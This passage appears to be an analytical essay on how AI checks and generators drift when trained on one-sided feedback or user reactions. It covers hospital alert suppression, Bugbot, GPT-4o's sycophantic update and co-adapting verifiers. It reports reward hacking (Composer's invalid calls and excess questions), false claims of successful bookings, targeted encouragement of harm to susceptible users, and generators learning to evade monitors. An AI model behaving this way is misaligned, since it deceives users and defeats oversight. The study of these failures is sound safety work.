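Take a learning method that would make at most M₊ false alarms and M₋ misses if it received the right answer after every case. As Raman, Subedi and colleagues (2023), in *Apple Tasting*, recount, Helmbold and colleagues showed how to convert it into a method for one-sided feedback whose expected number of mistakes over T cases is at most

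M₊ + 2√(T · M₋)

A short argument gives the same expression. The learner can follow the original method but, whenever that method would not flag a case, flag it anyway with a small probability *p*. This adds at most *p*T needless flags. The learner discovers a gap in its rule when one of the harmful cases in that gap is randomly flagged. This takes about 1/*p* misses on average, so all the gaps together cause at most M₋/*p* misses. A larger *p* means more needless flags and fewer misses. The total is lowest when the two bounds are equal, at *p* = √(M₋/T), and each is then √(T · M₋).

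With 100,000 cases, at most 100 false alarms and at most 10 misses, the bound is lowest when the learner flags cases at random at a rate *p* of 1%. The bound is then 2,100 mistakes: 100 false alarms, up to 1,000 needless flags from the random flagging, and up to 1,000 misses. With full feedback, the bound would be 110. If the learner never flags at random, *p* is zero and the argument puts no limit on the misses, because the learner can keep missing the same kind of harmful case for as long as such cases arrive.

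A better learning method can't always avoid the extra mistakes that one-sided feedback causes, as two cases from Raman and colleagues show. Suppose exactly one kind of action, out of infinitely many, is harmful. A learner with full feedback could flag nothing until its first miss, which would reveal the harmful kind. A learner with one-sided feedback gets no report of the miss, so it has to keep flagging harmless actions to search for the harmful kind, and its mistakes grow in proportion to √T. If instead every kind of action is harmful except one, the learner can flag everything, and its first false alarm reveals the exception. Safety monitoring looks much more like the first case, since harm is rare and takes many forms.

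Raman and colleagues prove that when some rule available to the learner fits every label, the number of unavoidable mistakes over T cases stays constant, grows with √T or grows with T, depending on which rules are available. Labels from real reviewers contain errors, so no rule fits them all. Theorists then measure regret, the number of mistakes beyond those of the best single rule in hindsight. The lowest achievable regret lies between √(LT/8) and 3√(LT log T), where L, the Littlestone dimension, is the number of mistakes that a worst-case opponent could force under full feedback with error-free labels. The average regret per case therefore still shrinks towards zero as T grows, so one-sided feedback slows learning down without making it impossible. But regret counts mistakes against the reviewers' labels, so if reviewers consistently clear one kind of harmful action, random flagging will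 only teach the check to treat that action as harmless.

The random choice is convenient but not essential. In *Deterministic Apple Tasting*, Chase and Mehalel (2025) worked out how well a learner can do without randomness when it combines advice from many experts. *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (2026) considers a learner that can choose the order in which it judges a set of cases, which is closer to a team working through a backlog.

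Most of these results assume an opponent who picks the worst possible cases. Real data are usually easier, but ordinary retraining can still fail on them. *Learning the Truth From Only One Side of the Story* (2020) analyses a "greedy" learner, which refits its model after each round to the labels it has received so far. A developer who retrains a monitor on its latest dismissals, and does nothing else, is running a greedy learner. Such a learner can miss the best rule even when it starts with a random labelled sample and cases arrive at random from an unchanging source. If an unlucky early batch places some kind of case just below the cut-off, the learner may never see another label for that kind. If the batch instead places harmless cases above the cut-off, the learner keeps flagging them and the new labels correct the error.

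Reviewers also have to keep looking at cases the check did not flag. *Fair Classification with Partial Feedback* (2024) criticises methods that explore only in the first few rounds, because they produce many false positives then, and proposes some exploration in every round instead. Continued exploration also matters for a monitor because a new version of the generator can introduce kinds of harm that were absent from the early rounds.

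### Suppressing alerts that doctors ignore

Hospitals have good reason to want checks that learn from dismissals. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses* reviewed patients' records and judged only 7.3% of one system's medication alerts clinically appropriate. Doctors responded inappropriately to only 6% of all alerts, but that rate was low because most alerts were useless. Within that 6%, appropriate alerts were almost twice as common as inappropriate ones, so they made up nearly 4% of all alerts. Doctors therefore responded wrongly to roughly half of the appropriate alerts. For a model that learns from doctors' responses, this error rate on appropriate alerts corresponds to *w*, which was 20% in the example above.

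Chen, Chokshi and colleagues (2020), in *Development, Implementation, and Evaluation of a Personalized Machine Learning Algorithm*, describe a system that suppressed alerts in live use at NYU Langone Health. The alert reminded clinicians to offer a shingles vaccine, and in December 2018 they ordered one in response to only 6.43% of alerts. A model predicted whether a clinician would react to the alert at a given appointment, and the system hid the lowest-scoring alerts, roughly half of the total. Every day the team retrained the model on data from January 2017 through the previous day. A clinician's past reactions to the alert counted most in the prediction, so clinicians who ignored it most often were likely to see it least, whether or not their patients needed the vaccine.

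Chen and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can measure how clinicians would have responded to an alert they never saw, so they switched the system on and off in alternate weeks for six weeks. Alerts fell by 42%, from about 6,124 a week to 3,541, while vaccine orders averaged 331 in the "off" weeks and 326 in the "on" weeks. This is decent evidence that the hidden alerts had been achieving little, though a modest fall in orders could easily go undetected with only three weeks of each.

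The "off" weeks also served partly the same purpose as random flagging, because clinicians could react to alerts that the model would have hidden. If the hospital left the system on permanently, it would stop collecting those labels. If retraining then recorded hidden alerts as ignored, it would use the model's own output as evidence of how clinicians behave. The target of suppressing half of the alerts prevents the share of hidden alerts from growing, but it doesn't ensure that the model hides the right ones.

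The stakes are higher with prescriptions. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Machine Learning Approach to Reduce Alert Fatigue*, trained models on 6,453 prescriptions that had triggered alerts at a Taiwanese teaching hospital. Their best model predicted with 88% accuracy whether the physician would accept the alert, and they propose withholding alerts, or showing them without interrupting, when the model predicts a rejection. Accuracy here means agreement with the physician. Even by that standard, about 18% of the predicted rejections were wrong, because the physician had accepted the alert. The model's inputs include the physician's identity, so two patients with the same disease and the same drug could get different protection because of their doctors' habits. Poly and colleagues also suggest emailing each physician a weekly report of all alerts, which would show the withheld ones,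 though possibly after the patient has started the drug.

Some of the overrides such a model would learn from are dangerous. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, reviewers judged 158 overrides inappropriate. Of these, 34 raised patients' risk of serotonin syndrome, a potentially fatal drug reaction, and 26 raised their risk of heart damage.

*The use of artificial intelligence to optimize medication alerts* (Graafsma, Murphy and colleagues, 2024) reviewed ten studies of such systems. The studies most often reported precision as the performance measure and the number of alerts as the outcome. Alert numbers fell by 14% to 90%. Hospitals had put only two of the ten systems into practice, and no study had validated its system externally. One model, developed on about 3.5 million alerts, could have removed 54% of them while keeping recall at 99% or higher. But the model was predicting users'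 responses, so its recall covered only the alerts that users heeded. Important alerts that users wrongly overrode did not count, so the high recall does not show that the model would avoid drift.

Another system in the same review learned from pharmacists' past recommendations about antimicrobial prescriptions and worked alongside a hand-built knowledge base. It caught five inappropriate prescriptions that the knowledge base had missed. Recall rose from 94% to 96%, and precision fell from 82% to 74%. This is the opposite of the drift in the worked example, plausibly because pharmacists' recommendations can point to problems that had triggered no alert.

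Hospitals can also treat dismissed alerts as suggestions for changes and let people decide which to make. VUMC's *AI aids efforts to cut nuisance alerts for health care teams* (2024) reports on a model at Vanderbilt University Medical Center that turned users' reactions to alerts into readable statements, for example that users are less likely to accept a breast cancer screening alert for a hospice patient. Of 1,727 suggestions, 76 matched changes that staff later made by hand, and interviews with clinicians supported another 20. Those 96 would have removed 9.3% of nearly three million alerts. The other 94% of the suggestions may include good changes that staff had not yet made, but applying them all automatically would have been a large risk. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* does not use reactions, which can reflect a doctor's impatience.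 It looks instead for evidence about the patient, in statements that the patient tolerates the drug.

Training on patient outcomes instead of what doctors clicked has a similar problem. Davis, Walsh and Matheny (2022), in *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools*, point out that a successful warning changes the treatment and so the outcome. If a doctor heeds an alert and the patient stays well, the record shows a warning followed by no harm, as it would after a false alarm. Updating the model on such records can remove the signals that made it useful. Davis and colleagues list this as an open problem. It would also affect a monitor of AI agents, because when the monitor blocks a deletion, no data is destroyed and the record shows no harm.

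### Bugbot's resolution rate

Cursor measures Bugbot mainly by its resolution rate, the share of reported bugs that developers address before merging the change. Zhao writes that the rate was 52% when Bugbot left its test phase in July 2025, "indicating the rest were false positives", and that it was nearing 80% by April 2026. The latest figure, 78.13%, comes from 50,310 pull requests in public repositories. A language model judged whether developers had addressed each comment. By the same method, Greptile, the next best product, reached 63.49% and GitHub Copilot 46.69%.

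Learned rules did not cause that rise. Until then, Cursor's engineers changed Bugbot by hand and released the changes that raised the resolution rate in tests. Developers' reactions were therefore already shaping Bugbot, though more slowly and through engineers. A change that stopped Bugbot from making a type of comment that developers don't act on would have passed the test even if those comments were correct.

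The resolution rate is a useful but rough measure of precision, because the reactions behind it are ambiguous. It also depends on how much work a comment requires. Atlassian, which makes a code reviewer called Rovo Dev, classified about 4,000 comments from its own projects. Developers resolved 36% to 43% of Rovo Dev's comments about readability, bugs and maintainability, but fewer of those about design, which often require broader changes. A team that optimises for resolution will therefore tend to get a reviewer that reports small, easily fixed problems. Atlassian recommends focusing on the comments that developers resolve and leaving higher-level improvements to human reviewers, which is reasonable as long as people still read the code.

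Precision can also change while the check stays the same. Davis and colleagues followed a model that predicts suicidal behaviour, and measured how many patients staff would have to screen to find one true case. The number rose from 19 to 136 in February 2021 because the hospital had begun applying the model to a much broader group of patients, but it stayed near 22 among the original patients. Bugbot's rate could also rise or fall with the kind of code that people submit.

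The resolution rate does not measure recall, because a bug that Bugbot never mentions is missing from both the numerator and the denominator. However, Zhao presents a chart showing the resolution rate rising even as Bugbot finds more bugs. A check drifting as in the worked example, where confirmed flags fell from 640 to 410, should find fewer. I therefore think Bugbot is unlikely to have drifted in that way over the period. The chart doesn't establish that recall rose, because the number of bugs in the code may also have changed. If a thousand pull requests used to contain 100 bugs and Bugbot found 60, and they now contain 200 and it finds 80, its recall has dropped from 60% to 40% even though it finds more bugs. This is a realistic possibility when coding agents write a growing share of the code.

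Cursor's other answer is that Bugbot learns from human reviewers' comments on problems it missed. Unlike in the worked example, some misses then become labels, but only those that human reviewers notice. In Atlassian's own projects, bugs made up 2.8 times as large a share of Rovo Dev's comments as of human reviewers' comments, which focused more on readability. If Cursor's customers review code in the same way, Bugbot will learn more about naming and layout than about bugs from their comments.

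Bugbot disables rules that consistently draw bad reactions, but this safeguard is also one-sided. A rule that makes Bugbot comment too much will draw bad reactions. If a rule stops Bugbot from reporting a bug, developers have no comment to downvote, and evidence against the rule can only come from a person who finds the bug independently.

### Standards that move with the outputs

The harmful actions and bugs discussed so far are fixed facts that a reviewer gets right or wrong. For many outputs, though, the standard depends partly on the reviewer's own judgment, and it changes. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine industry practitioners use a tool that builds automatic tests for a language model's outputs. Users marked outputs as good or bad, and the tool selected the tests that agreed best with their marks. The participants needed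 criteria before they could grade, but they discovered many of their criteria by grading. Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift.

Some of the change was learning, as five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria after seeing kinds of bad output they hadn't anticipated. The same five also reinterpreted existing criteria to fit what the model was doing. The task was to extract the names of entities from tweets, and two participants had a rule that every entity must be a proper noun. At first they failed any output that broke this rule. After seeing how often outputs did so, both wanted to pass outputs in which most of the entities were proper nouns. They had lowered their standard to one the model could meet, even though the model had not improved. One participant also twice gave a bad mark to an output they considered acceptable, to stay consistent with their earlier marks.

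A check retrained on the later marks would accept faults that the earlier version caught, and its verdicts would still match its graders'. The worked example assumed that reviewers make new "mistakes" in every round. Shifting criteria are one way this could happen, although it is debatable whether the shifts are mistakes. Shankar and colleagues compare the process to teachers revising a marking scheme as they read more essays, which often improves the scheme. They doubt that longer sessions would settle the criteria, since people were adapting them to the outputs in front of them. The study covered only nine people working on one task, which is too few to estimate how common or how large the effect is.

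Later work has found similar behaviour without settling what it means. In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024), evaluators who had seen the outputs were more likely to add criteria about formatting and readability. The study raises the question of whether such evaluators are discovering what they value or reacting to quirks in the examples. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) takes the more hopeful view and describes a tool that derives scoring rules from how people engage with outputs, on the grounds that they can't fully state their criteria in advance.

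Models also drift when they revise the standard themselves, sometimes towards strictness. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) had language models repeatedly revise a checklist for grading reports. The original checklist passed 97.2% of the correct reports. After free revision by Claude Opus, it passed 5.6% in one run and 11.1% in another, mainly because the model kept adding requirements that a report also recommend a fix for the problem. In a related experiment, a model tried to repair a faulty checklist by writing its own test reports and the verdict each should receive. The checklist's verdicts matched the intended ones on at least 71 of 72 test reports in every round, yet it passed only 5.6% of the correct reports. The model had written the test reports to the same mistaken standard as the checklist, and only the separately labelled reports exposed the error.

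## What a generator learns from users' reactions

A generator may learn from the same user reactions that cause a check to drift. If its reward depends on how users react, training strengthens whatever behavior leads to fewer corrections. Users make fewer corrections when the work is good, but also when they miss an error, when the generator avoids a risky job, or when an answer tells them what they want to hear.

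Suppose an assistant tries to book a flight and the booking fails. If it admits this, the disappointed user clicks thumbs-down, for a reward of −1. If it claims to have booked the flight, users who believe it click thumbs-up (+1), and those who find out react with a penalty of −L. When a share *d* of users find out before they react, the false claim earns (1 − *d*) − *d*L on average. This beats admitting the failure whenever

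*d* < 2 / (1 + L)

A thumbs-down counts the same whatever provoked it, so L is normally 1, and the false claim gets more reward on average unless every user finds out. Even if a discovered lie were penalized nine times as heavily as an admitted failure, lying would get more reward as long as fewer than one user in five found out. Training can make such claims more common even if the generator has no intention to deceive, as long as it produces one now and then.

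### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model noticeably more sycophantic, or prone to pleasing users at the expense of good answers. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. The company changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

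OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, each with its own weight. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

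Adding user ratings to the reward can make a flattering answer score higher than a candid one, even if the primary signal is unchanged. Suppose the primary signal gives the candid answer 0.8 and the flattering answer 0.6, while user ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. If ratings make up a share *w* of the total reward and the primary signal makes up the rest, the candid answer gets 0.8 − 0.3*w* and the flattering one gets 0.6 + 0.3*w*. The candid answer scores higher only while *w* is below one third. At *w* = 0.4, it gets 0.68 and the flattering answer gets 0.72, although the primary signal still scores the candid answer 0.2 higher.

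The combined reward was itself a check, and it had become worse at penalising flattery before the generator learned to flatter. The checks run after training also missed the flattery. OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, but none of those used to decide on a launch measured sycophancy. A/B tests, in which a small group of users tries the new version, also looked good. But they measured thumbs ratings, among other things, and a model trained to earn thumbs-ups will probably earn more of them whether or not its answers have improved.

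The best evidence against the update came from outside this loop, from expert testers who try out each model by hand. Some of them had said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because the users in the A/B test liked it, and later called that the wrong decision. It promised to test for sycophancy before launches and to let behavioural problems block a release even when A/B tests look good. Its list of changes doesn't include removing thumbs ratings from the reward. The company argues that the signal is often useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but this reason supports keeping the thumbs-down more than the thumbs-up.

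Paid raters can cause the same problem. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes how reward models learn to give higher scores to answers that mirror the user's opinion.

### Composer's two reward hacks

Cursor's coding model, Composer, learned to avoid negative rewards in ways unrelated to flattery. Composer works by making tool calls, which are structured requests to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded any training example that contained an invalid call, so on a task Composer would probably fail, making an invalid call avoided the negative reward that a real attempt risked. Jackson and colleagues report that Composer learned to make invalid calls on such tasks. They fixed this by counting those calls as negative examples.

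The second hack was subtler. Composer learned to ask a clarifying question when an edit looked risky, because part of its reward came from the edits it made and it wasn't penalised for code it didn't write. If a kept edit scores +1, a rejected edit −1 and a question 0, asking has the higher expected reward whenever the edit has less than a 50% chance of being kept. Cursor does want Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, which makes this habit harder to penalise than a broken call. But the reward function never discouraged asking too much, and without a change the rate of editing would have fallen steeply. The team noticed the decline in its monitoring and changed the reward function to stabilise the rate.

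In the live comparison of Composer 1.5 versions, users kept more edits and sent fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, but neither measure counts the work that the model avoided. A model that edits only when it is confident will have more of its edits kept, and a user who gets a polite question instead of an edit has little reason to complain. Cursor was tracking the editing rate separately, so avoidance probably doesn't explain the whole improvement, but the published comparison does not include that rate.

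Jackson and colleagues accept that live training gives a model more opportunities to cheat, but argue that it also makes cheating harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, and nothing contradicts that score. Real users have work to finish and are less forgiving, so every attempted hack "essentially becomes a bug report". They add that if the reward truly captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model by definition.

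That last step is true but doesn't help much, because a reward hack is a case where the reward has stopped capturing what users want. The two examples also don't fit the argument particularly well, since monitoring revealed the clarifying questions and the team doesn't credit user complaints with exposing the broken calls. Still, users add something that a benchmark lacks. A developer whose agent keeps asking questions and never edits anything will eventually say so, even if nobody at Cursor thought to measure it. This only works for failures the developer notices soon enough for the reaction to count. Someone who asks for a date filter will notice at once if the page crashes, but may not notice for weeks that the filter leaves out the last day of each month.

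### Failures that users cannot see

*Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) compares users who can judge the result with users who can't. In the experiment, very small language models attempted 30 tasks a day and trained each night on the attempts that a separate frozen model judged to have gone well, based on the user's reaction. Other language models or scripts played all the users.

The first setting was an online shop, where the simulated users knew whether they had got the right product. The models started at 13 points out of 100. After two weeks, four of the five that learned from reactions scored between 53 and 60, close to the 63 scored by models trained on the true outcomes. The fifth dropped to zero after its first night, when it trained on an attempt in which it had failed and the user had politely given up. The other four fell to between 9 and 22 by day 60, even though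 at most 10% of the attempts they trained on were failures. Kongsilp could not explain this decline. The users' ability to judge the outcome was evidently not enough by itself to sustain the gains.

In the second setting, customer service, customers asked for changes to bookings and orders but couldn't see the database that held the results. They often thanked the agent sincerely after it had charged the wrong card or missed a detail. The frozen model correctly read those thanks as approval, so 80% of the attempts it chose as lessons were failures. In the airline tasks, before any training, it found approval after 30% of failures and only 6% of successes. Thanks in those tasks were therefore evidence that the agent had done the wrong thing, plausibly because the agent should refuse some airline requests.

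After 30 days of learning from customers' thanks, the larger model's success rate on airline tasks had fallen from 25% to 2%, while models trained on true outcomes reached 35%. Across all tasks the gap was narrower, 4% against 13%, and was not statistically significant with three runs of each kind. Both overall rates were below the starting 23%, so learning from thanks was not the only problem. Larger models and real customers might produce quite different numbers. But interpreting the customers' reactions better could not have corrected what the model learned from them, because the customers didn't have the information needed to judge the outcome.

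Sometimes an assistant fails by leading the user to adopt a false belief. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined thumbs ratings on real conversations with Anthropic's model Claude, including some with signs that this had happened, and suggests that users can be unaware of it. The ratings cover whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different answer. Even so, users are unlikely to correct a belief that they don't know is wrong.

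A generator can also learn to create false impressions. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that had already been safety-trained, on feedback from simulated users. Another language model rated each conversation from the user's point of view. The researchers used the best-rated sixteenth as thumbs-up examples and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down examples, and repeated the process over several rounds.

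In one task, the model had to book a trip with a tool that always returned an error the user couldn't see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the model mentioned the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, to carry on as if nothing had happened, or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea. Constant failure is unrealistic, but tools that sometimes fail without the user seeing it are common.

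### Who receives the flattery

A generator may be able to distinguish between users who reward different behaviour. In another task from Williams and colleagues, simulated users told a chatbot therapist about a temptation such as gambling or drugs. Some gave good ratings when the chatbot encouraged them to give in. Even when only 2% of users did this, the chatbot learned to recognise them and encourage the harmful behaviour, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

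The model recognised susceptible users from background notes hinting that they were gullible. It learned the same behaviour even when the only difference was that susceptible users liked red and the others liked blue. When the opening messages were identical and the model had to tell users apart during the conversation, it made more mistakes, behaving harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of those with the others.

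Average ratings would not reveal harm to 2% of users. Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity didn't reveal it either, as the model's scores were no different after that training. The researchers chose feedback that rewarded harm, so the experiment doesn't show how many users give such feedback, but it does show that a model can learn the harmful behavior even when few do.

Often the generator has no way to tell what a user wants. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) studied this case in *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* by training small models on conversations with simulated users. Some of these users secretly wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong, and their share ranged from 0% to 50% across the models. The reward was a score for how each user felt at the end of the conversation. The researchers then tested the models on 1,000 Reddit posts in which people describe a conflict. Reddit's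 readers had judged half of the posters to be at fault.

The original model told 34% of the at-fault posters that they were not in the wrong. This share rose by three to four percentage points for every ten-point increase in the share of validation-seekers in training, and did not change when there were none. The retrained model also cleared more of the people who were blameless and remained at least as good at telling the two groups apart, so it had lowered its threshold for taking the poster's side. Asking the model to tell them if they were wrong hardly helped posters who were at fault. The share told they were not in the wrong rose by 11 points among those who asked, compared with 13 among those who made no request.

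When Zhang and colleagues let the model see each user's goal during training, it behaved more like the chatbot therapist. It sided with users who wanted validation at least 96% of the time, whether or not they were at fault, and became stricter with most other users. Hiding users' traits from a generator therefore prevents it from targeting susceptible users, but others then get some of the same flattery. In this experiment too, scores on standard sycophancy tests barely changed.

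The researchers also replaced the user's feelings with a rating from another language model, which was given neither the user's goal nor any instructions about agreement. Most of the effect remained, plausibly because the conversations still showed how pleased the user sounded. A developer who uses a second model to score conversations may wrongly believe that the reward no longer depends on user reactions.

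### Trials with real users

Simulated users behave as their designers specify, so trials with real users matter more. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial at Meta that rewarded a chatbot for heart reactions. Only about one message in a thousand receives a heart, so the team trained a reward model to predict hearts. The team combined this model's reward with rewards for helpfulness and safety, and randomly assigned users to one of three versions of the chatbot.

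| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on predicted hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in heart reactions | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The chatbot received more hearts partly because it became more cheerful and partly because it learned to say goodbye. Users often leave a heart at the end of a conversation, and in the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The aggressive version sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who hadn't finished. Both trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

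The 28% rise is from 100 to 128 hearts per 100,000 messages, so hearts remained rare. The fall in helpfulness is in another reward model's scores, so it doesn't show that users found the chatbot 16% less helpful. But the moderate version gained hearts with a much smaller loss in helpfulness, and a team that looked only at hearts would have picked the aggressive version.

Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), another group at Meta, went further in *CharacterFlywheel*, a report on chat characters for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. They tried models that predict thumbs-ups and found them unsuitable as a direct reward. Users tend not to give a thumbs-up when the chatbot asks a clarifying question, and tend to give one during the closing pleasantries. A generator trained on these predictions would learn to ask too few questions, whereas Composer learned to ask too many. Both habits come from how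 the reward scores a question, which has little to do with whether the question is useful.

Nie and colleagues now use the predictions only as one of several scores for choosing training examples. They became more cautious after one version beat its predecessor in 70.7% of comparisons scored by a reward model, while the depth of users' engagement fell by 2.9%.

The best live evidence in favour of learning from reactions comes from Ash, a mental-health chatbot made by Slingshot AI. In *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026) first tried different rewards on simulated users. When they chose replies only for how likely the user was to agree, the predicted chance of the user coming back rose almost as much as with their best-balanced mixture of 26 signals, and users showed fewer signs of distress. A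 dashboard tracking only those two measures would have shown improvement, but users' messages also became shorter, and the researchers concluded that users were disclosing less.

They then released a model trained on the mixture, which also rewarded signs of insight and penalised complaints. In a three-week trial with about 6,700 users in each group, the share who returned the next day rose by 2.15 percentage points, and the share who returned after a week by 2.60 points. Users also expressed more insight and more positive feelings. This is decent evidence that a careful mixture can avoid the worst effects of rewarding agreement. But the trial did not measure whether anyone's depression improved. Users also agreed with the chatbot more often, which could reflect better advice or more flattery. The company judged the agreement-only reward too risky to test on vulnerable people, so nobody knows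 how it would have compared in real use.

### Removing the bad examples

One safeguard is to have a second model read the conversations and discard harmful ones before training, even if users liked them. Williams and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o-mini as a "veto model". It often reduced the harm, but none of the four versions they tested worked best on every task. In the booking task, the veto stopped the generator from learning to claim falsely that bookings had succeeded. Instead, the generator learned to steer users away from booking, which the veto model was worse at recognising and users are less likely to discover. More generally, training a model on a monitor's verdicts can teach it to avoid detection.

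In the therapy and political conversations, the veto had a different weakness. It removed much of the clearly harmful material but left borderline examples that it classified as harmless, and the generator still learned to behave harmfully from those.

Mixing in ordinary safety training helped the therapy chatbot even less, including when safety examples made up three quarters of the data. It did improve the model's scores on the sycophancy and toxicity benchmarks, so a developer who relied on those scores would have concluded that the safety training had worked while the chatbot was still encouraging users to gamble.

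## What happens when generator and check are trained together

Trębacz, who presented OpenAI's automatic code reviewer for the company in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (2025), explained that the reviewer is part of the same model, Codex, as the coding agent whose work it reviews. At the time, the reviewer read every pull request in OpenAI's internal repositories, and more than 80% of developers' reactions to it were positive. Trębacz saw such reactions as a possible training signal but warned that the agent might come to write code in ways the reviewer doesn't catch.

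If a developer keeps training a pair like this, the reviewer may approve more and more of the agent's code while the code gets no better. This is called co-adaptation, and it can happen in three ways, none of which requires a model to intend it. The generator can find kinds of bad output that a fixed check passes. Training can make the check worse by changing weights it shares with the generator. Or feedback can reward the check more for accepting work than for examining it.

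A developer can't tell from the approval rate which of these is happening, or whether the code has improved. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), a generator trained against an imperfect verifier sometimes became more correct as the verifier accepted more of its answers, and sometimes less correct. The paper also describes cases where the verifier's entire training record is identical but correctness changes in different ways, so even a careful analysis of that record couldn't distinguish them.

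### Blind spots in a fixed check

Chen and Pan studied image generators trained with their own scores for their pictures as the reward. These generators allow a direct comparison between a judge that stays fixed and one that training can change.

Chen and Pan varied what the judge's score measured and which weights the judge used, which gave four versions. One score was how strongly the model favoured "yes" when asked whether the picture matched the prompt. The other was how well the model could remove noise added to the picture, which didn't involve checking the match. The judge used either a frozen copy of the original weights or the weights in training, which it shared with the generator. The generator had the same weights to train in all four versions, so any difference between a frozen and a shared judge comes from the judge.

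They then tested the generators on GenEval, a benchmark that measures whether pictures show the objects requested in the prompt. The original model scored 49.5 out of 100, and training changed the score as follows.

| What the judge scores | Frozen judge | Judge sharing the trained weights |
|---|---|---|
| Match with the prompt | −7.6 points | −9.4 points |
| Noise removal | −0.3 points | −0.2 points |

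Freezing the prompt-matching judge did not prevent the damage. In all five runs with a frozen judge, the judge's scores rose while the average score from three outside models built to predict human preferences fell. The noise-removal judge caused no meaningful loss on GenEval, although it made the pictures for each prompt less varied. Training a model on its own scores therefore doesn't always cause the loss.

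The pictures made under the prompt-matching judges still looked normal, even when they got details wrong. A cat that should have been looking out of a window faced the viewer instead, and a white truck became a van. A statistical measure also placed the pictures within the range of what the original model would produce, so a filter for strange outputs would probably have passed them. Penalising the generator for moving away from its starting point didn't solve the problem either. Quality still fell when the penalty was weak enough to let the generator learn, and stronger penalties mostly stopped the learning.

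A more accurate check leaves the generator less to exploit. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares two fixed verifiers for medical and scientific answers. The weaker one agreed with a reference panel of models 76–82% of the time, and the stronger one 92%. The generator trained against the weaker verifier peaked at step 200 and then declined, while the one trained against the stronger verifier was still improving at the end of training. But even with the stronger verifier, the panel rejected 15–28% of the points the generator was newly getting credit for.

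Whether a check scores too high or too low matters, as well as how often it is wrong. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) describes training one model against several deliberately degraded verifiers while an exact verifier recorded its true score. The model exploited verifiers that gave too much credit for something it could learn to do, such as padding its answers. One degraded verifier's scores ended well below the true ones, but training against it still raised the true score from 0.731 to 0.875 in one run and 0.840 in another. Two runs with the exact verifier reached 0.838 and 0.905.

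Joint training is risky when the check has drifted towards flagging less, because the generator can exploit that leniency.

### Shared weights that change the judge

When the judge shared weights with the generator during training, Chen and Pan's generator lost another 1.8 points on GenEval. This drop alone doesn't show that the judge got worse, because the generator could exploit blind spots in this version too. Chen and Pan therefore set aside 300 prompts before training, each paired with one matching and one non-matching picture, and had the judge score these same pictures throughout training.

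The judge's AUC here is the probability that it scores the matching picture above the other one, so guessing would give 0.5. The frozen judge stayed at 0.812 because neither its weights nor the pictures changed. The shared judge fell to a median of 0.630 over five runs, with a clear loss in every run. Its chance of ranking a pair the wrong way round rose from about 19% to 37%. It did worst on near misses, pictures that only partly matched the prompt, where its AUC fell to 0.585.

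The judge got worse because it shared weights with the generator, and training changed those weights to produce different pictures. Nothing in the training rewarded the judge for being lenient, since Chen and Pan had blocked the part of the calculation that would have changed it directly to raise its scores. A developer could cause the same kind of damage in a code reviewer just by updating the coding model behind it.

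A fixed set of test cases can reveal this damage, but not whether a generator is exploiting the check's blind spots. The frozen judge's score on the test pictures stayed at 0.812 while the generator trained with it lost 7.6 points.

In language models, sharing weights can do more harm. In *Soft-SVeRL*, Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) trained a model to follow instructions such as "write exactly three bullet points and mention Paris". A checklist splits each request into requirements, a verifier judges whether the answer meets each one, and the reward is based on the share judged met. When the same model both wrote and verified the answers, the measured reward rose over 400 steps, but the model's score on IFEval, a benchmark that tests such instructions with exact rules, fell from 73.9% to 55.1%.

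A generator trained against a separate verifier can raise its reward only by writing answers that the verifier already scores highly. A model that verifies itself can also raise its reward by approving its own answers more often. Dash and colleagues call the result "always-yes collapse". Training does not favor better answers over easier approval, since both raise the same reward.

Other experiments help to separate the effect of a weak verifier from the effect of one that changes during training. With a fixed copy of the original model as the verifier, the generator scored 73.8% after 200 steps, unchanged by the training. Larger separate verifiers raised its score to 84.2% and 85.0% after 500 steps. The runs had different lengths, so the scores aren't strictly comparable, but a fixed verifier no better than the generator seems not to have helped, while one that changed along with the generator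 was harmful.

Dash and colleagues stabilised the self-verifying version. They trained the verifier on examples with known labels, added recent outputs from the generator, had the verifier vote several times on each requirement, and penalised yes votes on answers that had failed overall. The best combination of these methods reached 77.0% after 100 steps, a gain of about three points, compared with ten or eleven from the separate verifiers.

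### How a frozen judge goes out of date

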